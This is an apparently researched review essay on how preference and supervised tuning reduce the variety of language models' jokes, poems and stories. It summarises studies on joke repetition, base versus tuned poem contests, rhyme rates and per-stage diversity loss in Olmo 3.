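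Tuned models were still repeating themselves in 2025 and 2026, sometimes with the same material. Zhang and colleagues show five identical answers to a request for a coffee joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. ChatGPT had told that joke 18 times in January 2023, which put it fourteenth on the list. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* gives an example of its starting model's jokes, in which a man asks a librarian for books on Pavlov's dogs and Schrödinger's cat. That joke isn't on the list, so the most common jokes may differ from model to model, even if each model has only a few. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) found repetition beyond jokes in *Persona Generators*. When they simply asked a model for diverse personas (descriptions of imaginary people), the personas' answers to questionnaires typically clustered around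 stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues ran their joke tests on models older than the frontier models of late 2026, which may repeat themselves more or less often.

### Are varied jokes funnier?

None of the results above measure whether the more varied jokes were good. Researchers could test whether tuning makes a model less funny by having people rate jokes from a base model and its tuned versions without knowing which model wrote each joke. The human ratings that follow are only indirect evidence on this question because they come from a competition between finished joke-writing systems.

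The competition was part of SemEval, a yearly series in which research teams build systems for the same language task. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) asked for short jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese. Each joke had to meet a condition, such as including two words that rarely occur together or relating to a recent headline, so repeating a familiar joke would have been little help. In a second part, the systems wrote captions for GIFs. The organisers provided only the inputs, with no labelled jokes to learn from.

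People then compared the entries in pairs and chose the funnier one. According to the results page for the competition, MWAHAHA, anyone on the internet could vote, and the organisers also paid annotators. Systems shared a rank when the votes couldn't reliably separate them. Thirty-seven teams submitted systems, some of them with many stages. The organisers' own baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first place in every part, so the more elaborate systems were hardly funnier than a plain chat model. The ratings are relative, so they don't measure how funny any of the systems was.

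One of the elaborate systems depended on variety. In *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) generated 50 candidate jokes for each item with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They removed near-duplicates, then chose a winner with a program trained on human choices between jokes. Their system ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. They argue that current models can easily produce plausible jokes, and that it is harder to pick the one an audience will like.

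If they are right, variety is valuable even when most of the jokes are poor, because fifty copies of one joke leave nothing to choose from. A base model might be a good source of candidates. But the competition gives this idea little support. Tikhonov and Ivanov got their variety from tuned models, and even with fifty candidates and a trained selector, they only tied for first place with the simple baseline.

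Their work also casts doubt on studies that use a language model as the judge. They asked a model which joke in a pair was better and compared its answers with people's choices. It agreed with people on 41% of pairs from Reddit, 32% of pairs rated by paid assessors and 37% of pairs from their own joke-rating site, where chance would give 50%. Their own program, which scored jokes on 17 features such as wordplay and exaggeration, did much better, at 83%, 64% and 77%. But when they trained it on the Reddit pairs and tested it on the other two sets, it fell to 52% and 51%, so Reddit users' votes were almost no help in predicting what the other two groups would find funny.

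*HumorGen* (2026) compares three versions of a joke-writing model with 7 billion parameters, one trained with SFT, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Llama 3.3 70B judged jokes by 15 models on 50 of the SemEval headlines. The SFT version won 449 of its 700 comparisons, the DPO version 445 and the GRPO version 409. GPT-5 came first with 605 wins. Taken at face value, these results show that preference tuning didn't change how funny the jokes were, and that reinforcement learning may have made them slightly worse. However, the judge was a language model, so people might have preferred different jokes. The results also don't include a base model.

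### Puns and tokens

The old puns have another possible explanation, unrelated to tuning. A language model receives text as a series of token numbers, without the letters or the sounds. "Two-tired" and "too tired" sound the same, but nothing in their token numbers shows this. The model has to learn it indirectly, from text in which people rhyme, pun or discuss pronunciation. If it hasn't learned that two phrases sound alike, a punchline that depends on them looks unrelated to the set-up. Such a model could correctly repeat a pun from its training data, but if it wrote a new one, the punchline would probably be more or less random.

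One of ChatGPT's rarer jokes fits this account well. A cookie goes to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized". When Jentzsch and Kersting asked why this was funny, ChatGPT said it was a pun on "categorized", which sounds only vaguely similar and has nothing to do with gyms.

Most of the jokes that ChatGPT repeated don't depend on sound, however. Nine of the 25 need two differently spelled words or phrases to sound alike, such as the bicycle joke and the one about oysters that don't give to charity because they're shellfish. Those nine account for 234 of the 920 appearances on the list. Nearly all the others use a word or phrase with two meanings, such as the math book's "problems". (This counts the scarecrow's "outstanding" as one word with two meanings. Counting it as a sound pun would raise the 234 to 374.) A model doesn't need to know how "problems" sounds to make a new joke of this kind. Since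 most of the jokes ChatGPT repeated weren't sound puns, tokens were probably not the main obstacle to writing new ones.

ChatGPT's new jokes also failed for reasons other than sound. When asked for a joke about cats, it wrote that a cat put his paw in the air because he wanted to catch a snowflake, which contains no pun. It did better with a joke about a physics student who broke up with a lab partner because there was no chemistry, though Jentzsch and Kersting think it adapted that from an existing joke about two teachers.

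ChatGPT also seemed to have some information about how words sound. It accurately explained 23 of the 25 top jokes, including the two-tired bicycle and a banana that went to the doctor because it wasn't "peeling" well. One of its two failures was a sound pun, in which a chicken crosses the playground to get to the other slide. ChatGPT missed the similarity to "the other side" and brought in sliding in baseball. The other failure was a joke about a man who wanted cold hard cash, which doesn't depend on sound. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the jokes are famous and ChatGPT may have memorised explanations of them too.

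In another test, Jentzsch and Kersting took 19 of the jokes and replaced the words that carried the pun, keeping the question-and-answer form and the odd subject. ChatGPT had recognised all the originals as jokes, but it called only about half of the altered versions jokes. It was therefore responding to something besides the form and the subject, perhaps the wordplay or the familiar wording of a joke it had memorised.

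Tokens are a poor explanation for the repetition. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested told much more varied jokes when asked for five at a time, even though their tokens hadn't changed. A base model and its tuned version also normally split ordinary text the same way, so tokens alone can't make one more repetitive than the other. Tokens probably do make new sound puns worse in both kinds of model. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking both kinds for sound puns and for satire, which rarely depends on pronunciation. If the tuned model also repeated itself more than the base model in satire, the cause would have to be something other than tokens.

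## Poems: originality and pleasantness

For poems, unlike jokes, people have directly compared a base model's work with that of its tuned versions. West and Potts ran a set of small contests in which judges found the base model's poems the most original but usually preferred a tuned model's poems.

### The contest

GPT-4 listed everyday topics, and each model wrote four-line poems on them from a plain request with no examples. The 70B models were much better at this than the 8B models, so West and Potts compared poems from only three 70B models: the base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full. For each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), they randomly picked five poems per model, for a total of 15 poems per topic.

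The judges came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They saw two poems at a time and answered one of three questions: which was more original, which was more pleasant, or which they preferred. Four topics and three questions made 12 contests of 60 comparisons each, or 720 choices in all.

To turn choices between pairs into a ranking, West and Potts used a variant of the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every poem $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that the probability of poem $i$ beating poem $j$ is

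$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A program then finds the strengths that make the judges' choices most probable. If A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C three times out of four, the best-fitting strengths are in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1. A's predicted chance of beating C is therefore 90%, even if no judge compared the two. This matters because 60 comparisons can't cover all 105 possible pairs of the 15 poems.

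The table shows how many of the four topics each model won.

| Question | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tulu-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most original | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Most pleasant | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Most preferred | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The base model's median rank for preference was 10.5 out of 15, where 8 is the middle, so its one preference win came from an unusually popular poem. The preference rankings had an average correlation of 0.34 with the pleasantness rankings and −0.08 with the originality rankings. Over four contests, the average correlation between unrelated rankings of 15 poems would typically be within about 0.13 of zero, so −0.08 is best read as no relationship, while 0.34 is probably a real but modest one.

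West and Potts suggest that tuned models write pleasant poems because raters like them and preference tuning rewards what raters like. The correlations fit this account but don't test it, because these judges had no part in training the models.

### How much four wins can prove

If all three models were equally good, a model named in advance would win all four originality contests one time in 81, so the four wins are fairly strong evidence for such a small study. The zero for pleasantness is much weaker evidence, because any given model would win none of the four contests about 20% of the time by chance. One preference win in four is close to what chance would give.

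The individual winners are uncertain because each poem appeared in only eight comparisons on average. Among 15 equally good poems, the top one would usually win six or seven of its eight by chance. But chance would spread the wins among the models, so it can't easily explain a clean sweep.

Winning all four contests doesn't show that the base model's poems were more original on average. West and Potts scored only the best poem because people tend to judge art by its best examples, and this favours a model whose poems vary a lot. Suppose each model's originality scores follow a bell curve with the same average, but the base model's scores are twice as spread out. The base model would then supply the most original of the 15 poems about 70% of the time, and would win all four contests about a quarter of the time. A reader would benefit from that spread only by reading many poems and keeping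 the best.

The base model may also have benefited from the mix of poems being judged, since ten of the 15 came from tuned models. Three of Llama-Instruct's five coffee poems begin "Rich aroma fills the air", the other two begin "Steaming cup, aromatic delight", and all five of its sleep poems begin with the word "Softly". A judge who saw several of these would probably find the next one unoriginal, although it might have seemed fresh alone. The originality results may therefore partly reflect how varied each model's poems were. Having each judge rate only one poem would separate originality from variety.

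These results come from one model family, four topics and one very short form. They might well hold for sonnets or for another model family, but the contest included neither.

### Oddness and merit

The coffee poem judged most original opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and describes neurotransmitters going insane. Few readers would dispute that verdict, since biochemistry is a fresh way to write about coffee. The poem judged most pleasant is one of the "Rich aroma" poems. Its author is given as one tuned model in the main text and another in the appendix. The repeated opening suggests Llama-Instruct, as in the appendix.

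The winning poem about sleep is harder to defend as original. It praises sleep's "receding power" and uses the word "thy", like the work of a minor poet from two hundred years ago. The judges may have chosen it only because it was unlike the tuned models' poems. West and Potts don't describe any check for lines copied from existing poems, and a judge who had never seen the source of a copied line would probably call it original.

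Mistakes can also look like originality. Another of the base model's sleep poems asks for lessons in being "kind and unhard". A poet might choose "unhard" for its awkwardness, but the model may just have drawn an unlikely token. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *what genre of writing is ai generated poetry* (2024), describes poetry as intentionally breaking the usual structures of language to surprise the reader, and raises the possibility that this is the opposite of what language models do. A base model can surprise the reader, but it can't supply the intention. A useful control would be to swap a few words at random in a tuned model's poem. If judges rated the altered version more original, their ratings would partly be measuring oddness.

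West and Potts point out that nobody has good evidence that crowd preference tracks artistic merit. The same doubt applies to crowd ratings of originality. In 2024 Porter and Machery tested people on short poems by well-known poets and on imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. *GPT Poetry* reports that they used the first five imitations of each poet, regardless of quality. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written Chinese verse, reports that these lay readers had a lot of trouble telling the poems from the imitations. Readers who can't tell a famous poet from an imitation may still notice which of two poems is more unusual, but their judgment of which is better art is weak evidence.

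Readers with more training did better in *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026). Five Korean literature majors ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally each read as human-written. Each set had one human poem, one ordinary GPT-5.2 poem and one that GPT-5.2 wrote with guidance. A poem earned two points for first place and one for second. The human poems averaged 48.8 points out of a possible 80, the guided poems 45.0 and the ordinary GPT-5.2 poems 26.2. The readers agreed only moderately, at 0.378 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were also judging naturalness, and a conventional poem can read very naturally.

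In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates couldn't tell one model's poems from those of established poets. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's poems as human. But before the test, the researchers had cut 30 generated poems to 18, partly to remove near-duplicates. A reader who sees three poems from a list like that is unlikely to notice that a model repeats itself.

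### Readers of untuned models

None of these reader studies compares a base model with its tuned version. The nearest blind test of base-model poetry is from 2021, when Köbis and Mossink used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from before preference tuning became standard. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) describes their two studies, which tested whether people could recognise its poems, how confident they were, and whether they disliked machine-written verse. *Who Wrote This Line?* reports that readers had real difficulty recognising the poems when a person had intervened in producing them. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes an experiment in which readers gave the highest beauty ratings to machine-written Japanese haiku with human intervention, above both human haiku and machine haiku without it. Some of a good machine poem's quality may therefore come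 from the person who helped produce it.

The same difficulty applies to *I Am Code* (2023), the book West and Potts cite in their opening sentence. It collects poems by code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model meant for writing computer code, and its editors, Brent Katz, Josh Morgenthau and Simon Rich, claim that newer and more heavily tuned models write worse poems. In an extract published by Daily Maverick as *The tortured ‘I’ in AI*, they explain that ChatGPT and code-davinci-002 both came from GPT-3, but that OpenAI had made ChatGPT polite and predictable. When asked for a poem about humans, ChatGPT wrote rhyming reassurances, while code-davinci-002 repeated a line about its dead creator nine times and then called for help eight times.

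The contrast is vivid, but the editors compared a typical ChatGPT poem with the best of 10,000 poems, which they spent a year going through, according to The Mary Sue. They also steered the model. The radio programme This American Life reported in 2024 that they showed it imitations of great poets that it had already written, then told it to write in its own voice about its hardships, its joys and its ambivalence towards the human world. Later they fed back the poems they liked and asked for more. The editors concede that keeping the cheerful poems might have produced a different book.

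The editors left the poems unaltered. Hachette Book Group's author page for *code-davinci-002* gives the usual settings as a temperature of 0.7 and a maximum of 256 tokens. Untuned models can evidently be monotonous as well as surprising. When the editors asked for a cheerful poem about humans, the model wrote that it was a god and then repeated the claim indefinitely. The low temperature may have encouraged this repetition.

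This American Life reports that the Pulitzer Prize-winning poet Sharon Olds thought the poems good enough to put their author on the waiting list for a creative writing degree. Selmer Bringsjord, a researcher who had long been sceptical of claims about machine minds, called them "really phenomenal", but wanted to know more about the prompts before giving a firm judgement. Both knew a machine had written the poems, and neither compared them with a tuned model's poems under equal conditions. The book is best read as the history of an idea that West and Potts later tested.

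### Rhyme before and after tuning

Rhyme is easier to measure than originality because a program can detect it from a pronunciation guide. In *Cultural Collapse* (2025), Heuser used rhyme to compare the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1. Each model received the first five lines of an existing poem and had to finish it at the original length. Heuser removed completions that seemed memorized and counted a poem as rhymed if at least four lines in ten rhymed. This rule had 88% precision and 90% recall against human labels.

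When the opening came from a postwar poet, the tuned model's completions rhymed about 60% of the time and the base model's about 10%. Real postwar poems rhymed 4% of the time. The tuned model also rhymed more often for poems from every earlier period. This difference doesn't depend on taste, and it is larger and clearer than any in the poem contest.

The comparison may still overstate the effect of tuning. A base model given five lines of verse can continue in the same style, but a tuned model is more likely to treat the lines as part of a request for a poem and write its usual kind. If the base model sometimes switched to prose, those completions would also have counted as unrhymed.

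By default, chat models write poems that almost always rhyme. Heuser asked nine models for poems without mentioning rhyme, and between 93% and 99% of the poems rhymed. Among human poets, the rate was between 84% and 91% even in the most traditional periods since 1600. When the prompt asked for unrhymed verse, 53% of the models' poems still rhymed. Gemini Pro had the highest rate, at 88%, while Llama's was 25%. Walsh, Preus and Gronski had earlier found that ChatGPT tends to write rhymed four-line stanzas in iambic metre, and sometimes does so even when the prompt asks for something else.

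The base and tuned versions of Llama share their pretraining data, so that data alone can't explain the gap in rhyming between them. The web is full of old, rhyming poems, but Heuser found no meaningful difference in rhyme between the poems that models had probably seen in training and those they probably hadn't. That check used respectable collections of published verse, so it doesn't tell us much about song lyrics, greeting cards and amateur poems, which could also have taught the models to rhyme.

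Not all language models rhyme too much. *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation* (2024) compared several older kinds of poetry generator with the human poems they were trained on. It found too little rhyme, among other shortcomings, as *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* notes in its review of the field.

### A million poems

Poems that all rhyme can still differ in which rhymes they use. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) measured which words and rhymes 16 tuned models use. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had each of 19 models write a prompt for every combination, so that no single wording would dominate. The 16 tuned models then answered all the prompts, producing about 1.13 million poems, or roughly 70,000 each.

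The poems are very repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the smallest Ministral model used it in 65%. Other words and phrases are common only within one model family. "Plea" appears in 26% to 53% of the poems by Google's Gemma 3 models, depending on the model's size, but in no more than 2% of any other model's. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

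Yet the models also used many different rhymes, at least occasionally. Among rhymes at most two lines apart, the least varied model used 9,817 different pairs and the most varied used 20,077. The most common 1% of each model's pairs (about 200 pairs for the most varied model) made up between 31% and 50% of all its rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton call this laziness, meaning that the models have a wide range of rhymes but rarely use it. Larger models used more different rhymes, but even the small ones used thousands, so a shortage of rhymes can't explain the repetition.

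In a collection of 1,442 human poems from the Poetry Foundation, the top 1% of rhyming pairs made up only 12% of rhymes. Much of the gap could come from sample size. For example, a poet might take half of all rhymes from 100 stock pairs and the other half from 9,900 rarer ones, choosing evenly within each group. In a huge body of work, all 10,000 pairs would appear, and the top 1% would be the stock pairs, with 50% of the rhymes. In a sample of 1,000 rhymes by the same poet, only about 590 different pairs would appear, so the top 1% would be six pairs, with about 6% of the rhymes.

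Each model wrote about 49 times as many poems as the human collection contains, so its figure would be higher even if it rhymed as people do. Matthews and Hamilton warn that the human collection is much smaller and has a different mix of forms and topics, and they treat it only as an approximate baseline. The collection also pools the work of many published poets, which should make it more varied than any one writer's work. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model, with the same mix of forms as the human collection, would give a fairer figure.

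The long list of rare rhymes is weaker evidence of skill than it may seem. Some of the pairs probably rhyme by accident in poems that weren't meant to rhyme, and Matthews and Hamilton make no claims about the quality of the poems. Some of the words that only one model family used are errors, such as "unrelentless", which appears in 20 poems by Qwen models.

The study also can't show that tuning caused the repetition, because all 16 models are tuned. A base model might favour "light" too, just as base models favour the number 7. Matthews and Hamilton released their prompts but not the poems, so researchers who wanted to check this with the base versions of Llama 3.1 or Olmo 3 would have to generate both sets of poems.

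## Stories, and the training stage that narrows them

The poem comparisons did not show which part of the tuning changed the writing. Researchers studying stories have measured some of the intermediate tuning steps. The most detailed study, by Karouzos and colleagues, covers 15 tasks and 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model.

### Thirteen versions of one model

One of the 13 is the base model, from which the others descend. Six form two lines, Think and Instruct, each with a checkpoint after SFT, another after DPO and a final one after reinforcement learning. The last six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or general tasks.

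Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training with different data. Think-SFT learned from about 2.3 million answers with chains of reasoning, all written by just two models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct-SFT learned from about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, taken from a wider range of sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

Karouzos and colleagues took 500 premises from WritingPrompts, a collection from a Reddit forum where people post story ideas for others to write up. Each version wrote 16 stories per premise. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, then compared them with the base model's stories and picked the better ones. In the table, "word variety" is a count of different words and phrases, scaled from 0 to 1.

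| Version | Vendi score | Embedding distance | Word variety | Wins against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | 0.540 | 0.23 | – |
| Think-SFT | 2.9 | 0.240 | 0.73 | 96.8% |
| Think-DPO | 2.6 | 0.205 | 0.83 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 2.6 | 0.199 | 0.80 | 97.3% |
| Instruct-SFT | 3.2 | 0.276 | 0.72 | 93.1% |
| Instruct-DPO | 2.8 | 0.225 | 0.80 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 2.6 | 0.202 | 0.79 | 97.3% |
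| RL-Zero (range of six) | 6.7–7.0 | 0.523–0.546 | 0.29–0.40 | 49–55% |

By the Vendi score, sixteen stories from the base model amount to about seven distinct stories, while sixteen from either finished model amount to fewer than three. The finished models also won over 97% of the comparisons.

The judge was a language model, and Karouzos and colleagues treat its verdicts as supplementary evidence. A model judge did worse than chance at predicting which jokes people would prefer, so it is reasonable to doubt the verdicts on stories too. But poor judging alone can hardly explain a margin of 97 to 3. Much of what the base model wrote was probably broken. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the Gap* that base models given a plain story prompt often produce repetitive text or something that isn't a story. If the Olmo 3 base model did the same, part of its 6.9 comes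 from text that no reader would count as a story.

### More words, fewer stories

Stories are a clear example of Olmo 3's outputs becoming more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. In the Think line, embedding distance falls from 0.54 to 0.20 while word variety rises from 0.23 to 0.80.

The word measure pools all sixteen stories and counts the different sequences of one to five tokens. It then divides each count by the number of different items one would expect from random draws, so that long texts don't score badly just for being long. With $U$ different sequences among $T$ in total, and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the score for one sequence length is

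$$\frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

Suppose the stories contain 10,000 sequences and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The denominator is then about 9,500, so the score is 0.21 if 2,000 of the sequences are distinct and 0.80 if 7,600 are.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuned models use varied wording for nearly identical content. "A dragon circled the burning village" and "above the blazing hamlet wheeled a great winged beast" share hardly any phrases but describe the same scene. Sixteen such versions would have high word variety and low embedding distance.

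This explains the tuned models' scores but not the base model's 0.23. A model that writes seven distinct stories should use many different phrases. The base model most likely repeats itself within a story. If each of its sixteen stories kept repeating a different sentence, the set would have sixteen subjects but very few different phrases. The word measure doesn't distinguish repetition within a story from repetition between stories.

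Peeperkorn and colleagues' results support this explanation. One of their measures, a Vendi score based on shared words and phrases, compares stories with one another, so it is much less sensitive to loops within a story. By that measure, word variety fell with tuning in all five model families they tested. The rise from 0.23 to 0.80 therefore probably reflects fewer loops at least as much as a richer vocabulary.

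Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to check whether sentences at the same position in two stories contradicted each other. A score above 1 means more contradiction than agreement. The base model scored 1.16, the final Think model 1.12 and the final Instruct model 1.02, so the tuned models' stories still differed in their facts. This is weak evidence of variety in fiction, since two stories with the same plot can contradict each other just because they are set in different towns.

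### Where the variety goes

The next table shows how many percentage points of the base model's embedding distance each stage removed. A plus sign means the stage restored some.

| Line | Tasks | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | All 15 | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | All 15 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | All 15 | none | none | −7 | 93% |
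| Think | Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct | Stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| RL-Zero | Stories | none | none | 0 | 100% |

On average, nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened at SFT, while Instruct also lost a good deal at DPO. Both lines used the same methods in the same order, so Karouzos and colleagues argue that the methods can't fully explain the difference, and that the stage at which variety is lost depends on the data. On their account, Think's SFT answers came from two related teachers and were so alike that training on them left little variety for DPO to remove. Instruct's wider range of sources left more variety after SFT, and DPO then removed much of it.

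Instruct's SFT started from Think-SFT, which had already lost 62% on average, rather than from the base model. The 38% loss is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT, the second of which restored some of what the first had removed (a median of 40% across tasks). Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a narrowed model may have effects of its own. Nobody has shown whether a fresh base model trained on Instruct's data would keep more or less variety than Instruct-SFT did.

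In stories, the second round restored only about an eighth of the embedding distance that the first round had removed, raising it from 0.240 to 0.276. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, Instruct-SFT was less varied than Think-SFT (0.129 against 0.160), so data from more sources evidently don't always produce more varied answers.

The losses also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Instruct's large DPO loss comes mostly from tasks such as summarising news articles, where DPO removed 44 to 53 points, and predicting the output of a program, where it removed 63. On stories it removed only 9 points. DPO removed 18% of the story variety left after SFT in Instruct and 15% in Think. Both lines lost most of their story variety at SFT, so stories barely show the contrast between the two lines that is the main evidence that data determine the stage at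 which variety is lost.

RL-Zero kept all of the base model's variety in stories, but its stories were only about as good, winning about half of their comparisons with the base model's. Presumably its training changed little here because it had little to do with fiction. Reinforcement learning can reduce variety more on the tasks it rewards. On code, the RL-Zero version trained with code rewards kept 90% of the base model's variety, while the version trained with general rewards kept 100%. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37 points of variety on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model rewarded for popular stories might lose variety in stories too.

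Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were less varied because it reasons before answering. They suppressed the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. Embedding distance for stories rose from 0.199 to 0.245, still less than half the base model's 0.540, and suppressing the reasoning didn't help on most other tasks. Training had changed which answers the model tended to give, whether or not it reasoned first.

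### Lost mistakes and lost answers

A model's answers also become less varied when it stops making mistakes, but that loss of variety is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this loss from real narrowing on six tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured embedding distance among all sixteen answers to a problem, then among only the correct ones.

On GSM8K, the distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085, so about 70% of the narrowing remains when wrong answers are left out. These correct answers agree on the final number, so the models' explanations became more similar.

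Karouzos and colleagues put the share that is real narrowing at 83% for following instructions with checkable conditions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP (short programming exercises) and under 10% for HumanEval (another programming test). These shares are uncertain, because dividing the averages in their results, as in the GSM8K example, gives about 65% for MBPP in the final Think model. Under both calculations, instruction following has the highest share and HumanEval the lowest.

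The HumanEval figure may also be too low. Calculating a distance requires at least two correct answers, and the base model was right only 18% of the time, compared with 81% for the final Instruct model. The base model's distance therefore comes from the problems it could solve, which were probably the easier ones. Correct programs for easy problems tend to look alike. The result also depends on the measure used. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct MBPP programs instead of their embeddings, the average difference fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the final Think model.

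Stories can't be marked right or wrong, so this study can't divide the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 in the same way. The base model's stories rarely won, so some of the fall must come from losing failed stories, but how much is unknown.

### Two studies that blame the later stages

Peeperkorn and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they studied stories written by earlier Olmo models. They chose 53 premises from WritingPrompts, each with at least 50 human stories written before chatbots became common. Every model wrote 50 stories per premise, at temperature 1 with top-p 0.95. To make sure the base models wrote stories, each prompt included the first 20 tokens of a different human story.

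Tuning reduced variety in all five model families (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo and OLMo 2). For the two OLMo families, Peeperkorn and colleagues also had checkpoints from between the training stages. SFT and DPO both lowered variety, while reinforcement learning had little effect. They name DPO as the main cause of the reduction.

Their case rests mostly on two measures that compare a model's stories with the human ones. Recall is the share of human stories that fall within the region of embedding space that the model's stories cover. MAUVE compares the overall distributions of the two sets. Both dropped steeply at DPO and much less at SFT. But recall can fall either because the model's stories become more alike or because they move away from the way people write on Reddit while still differing from one another. MAUVE is also ambiguous, because poor quality can lower it. Karouzos and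 colleagues measured only the differences between stories on the same premise, and by that measure most of the loss of variety in Olmo 3 happened at SFT.

The prompts differ too. Fifty human openings add some variety to any model's stories, even if the model would otherwise write the same story every time. This probably makes the overall gap look smaller than it is, and it could hide part of the loss at any stage. Finally, the two studies used models with different tuning data, so both findings could be correct for the models tested. The Tulu models' game scores fit this explanation, since the most harmful stage differed between the two games.

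In 2024 O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues set out in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* to measure how each step of a typical tuning recipe changes the variety of a model's output. Later researchers cite the paper as evidence about different stages. Karouzos and colleagues list it among the studies that blame the reward step for losses in creative tasks. Klypa and Cherednichenko cite it as earlier evidence, mainly from small models in the Pythia family, that fine-tuning narrows output. Both descriptions could be right if every step reduced variety, but the difference between them is a reason not to quote the paper as proof that one stage is to blame.

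### Narrowing without preferences

If SFT alone can narrow a model, preference judgements can't be the only cause. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested this by giving six models SFT on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, and no further training. They measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much the wording of answers to the same prompt overlaps. For short stories by OLMo-2-13B, the score rose from 12.3 to 24.5. It roughly doubled, or more, in four of the other five models. A model judge's rating of the OLMo stories also rose, from 3.7 to 4.8 out of 5.

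The exception was Qwen-3-8B, whose overlap fell slightly, from 24.9 to 22.3. Before the experiment, it was about twice as repetitive as the other models, and it tried to reason step by step even without a chat template. Klypa and Cherednichenko take this as a sign of earlier tuning. Researchers who treated it as a base model could wrongly conclude that SFT does no harm.

Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes. The model may ignore rare patterns in the tuning data, and it may forget some of what it learned in pretraining. They tested each cause by changing the loss, the quantity that training reduces. To address the rare patterns, they used focal loss, which multiplies the usual penalty for each token by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With $\gamma=2$, a token given 90% probability gets a weight of 0.01, and one given 10% gets 0.81,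 so the model learns relatively more from unlikely tokens. Focal loss reduced the overlap in OLMo's stories from 24.5 to 15.9.

GEM, a method meant to limit forgetting, reduced it to 13.2. The two methods combined reached 11.9, slightly below the base model, with a quality rating of 4.6. A model can apparently learn from the same example answers and still vary its wording as much as a base model does.

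That doesn't prove forgetting was the problem. Klypa and Cherednichenko show mathematically that GEM is equivalent to ordinary training on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. If training reached its ideal end point, the model would match an ordinarily tuned one at a higher temperature. For example, if the sharpened copy used a temperature of 0.5, the trained model would behave like the ordinary one at a temperature of 2. Real training stops well short of that point, so the two needn't match in practice. Still, part of the recovered variety may come from flatter word probabilities rather than from remembering more of pretraining.

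Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, attribute the narrowing of stories to the tuning data. They collected stories that began "Once upon a time" from base and tuned models in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Another model labelled each story with one word for each of eight features, including its genre, its location and the name of its main character. The researchers then averaged the entropy of the labels. This measure is less sensitive to wording than Self-BLEU because it is based on the story's content.

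Stories became more varied with model size among base models but less varied among tuned ones. Springer and colleagues suggest that a larger model can match its tuning data more closely, including the data's narrow range of subjects. This fits their SFT experiments, in which stories were less varied the more closely a model matched the tuning data, and adding more tuning examples reduced variety further.

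They describe the probability of a text $y$ as a sum over everything it could be about:

$$P(y)=\sum_z R(z)\,Q(y\mid z)$$

Here $z$ is the content, such as a ghost story set in a lighthouse, $R(z)$ is how often the model chooses that content, and $Q(y\mid z)$ is how it turns the content into text. Developers want SFT to improve $Q$. But the tuning examples also have a distribution of subjects, and ordinary SFT teaches the model to copy it, which narrows $R$.

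To test this, Springer and colleagues protected $R$ and let $Q$ change. They pretrained models on documents that each began with short notes on the content. During SFT, the models saw the notes for each answer but were not trained to predict them. When asked for a story, such a model first writes notes, much as it would have done before tuning, and then writes a story to fit them. A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the ordinary tuned model and the base model. This suggests that learning to answer well is not enough to narrow the stories. However, the method also changes pretraining, so the test isn't perfectly clean.

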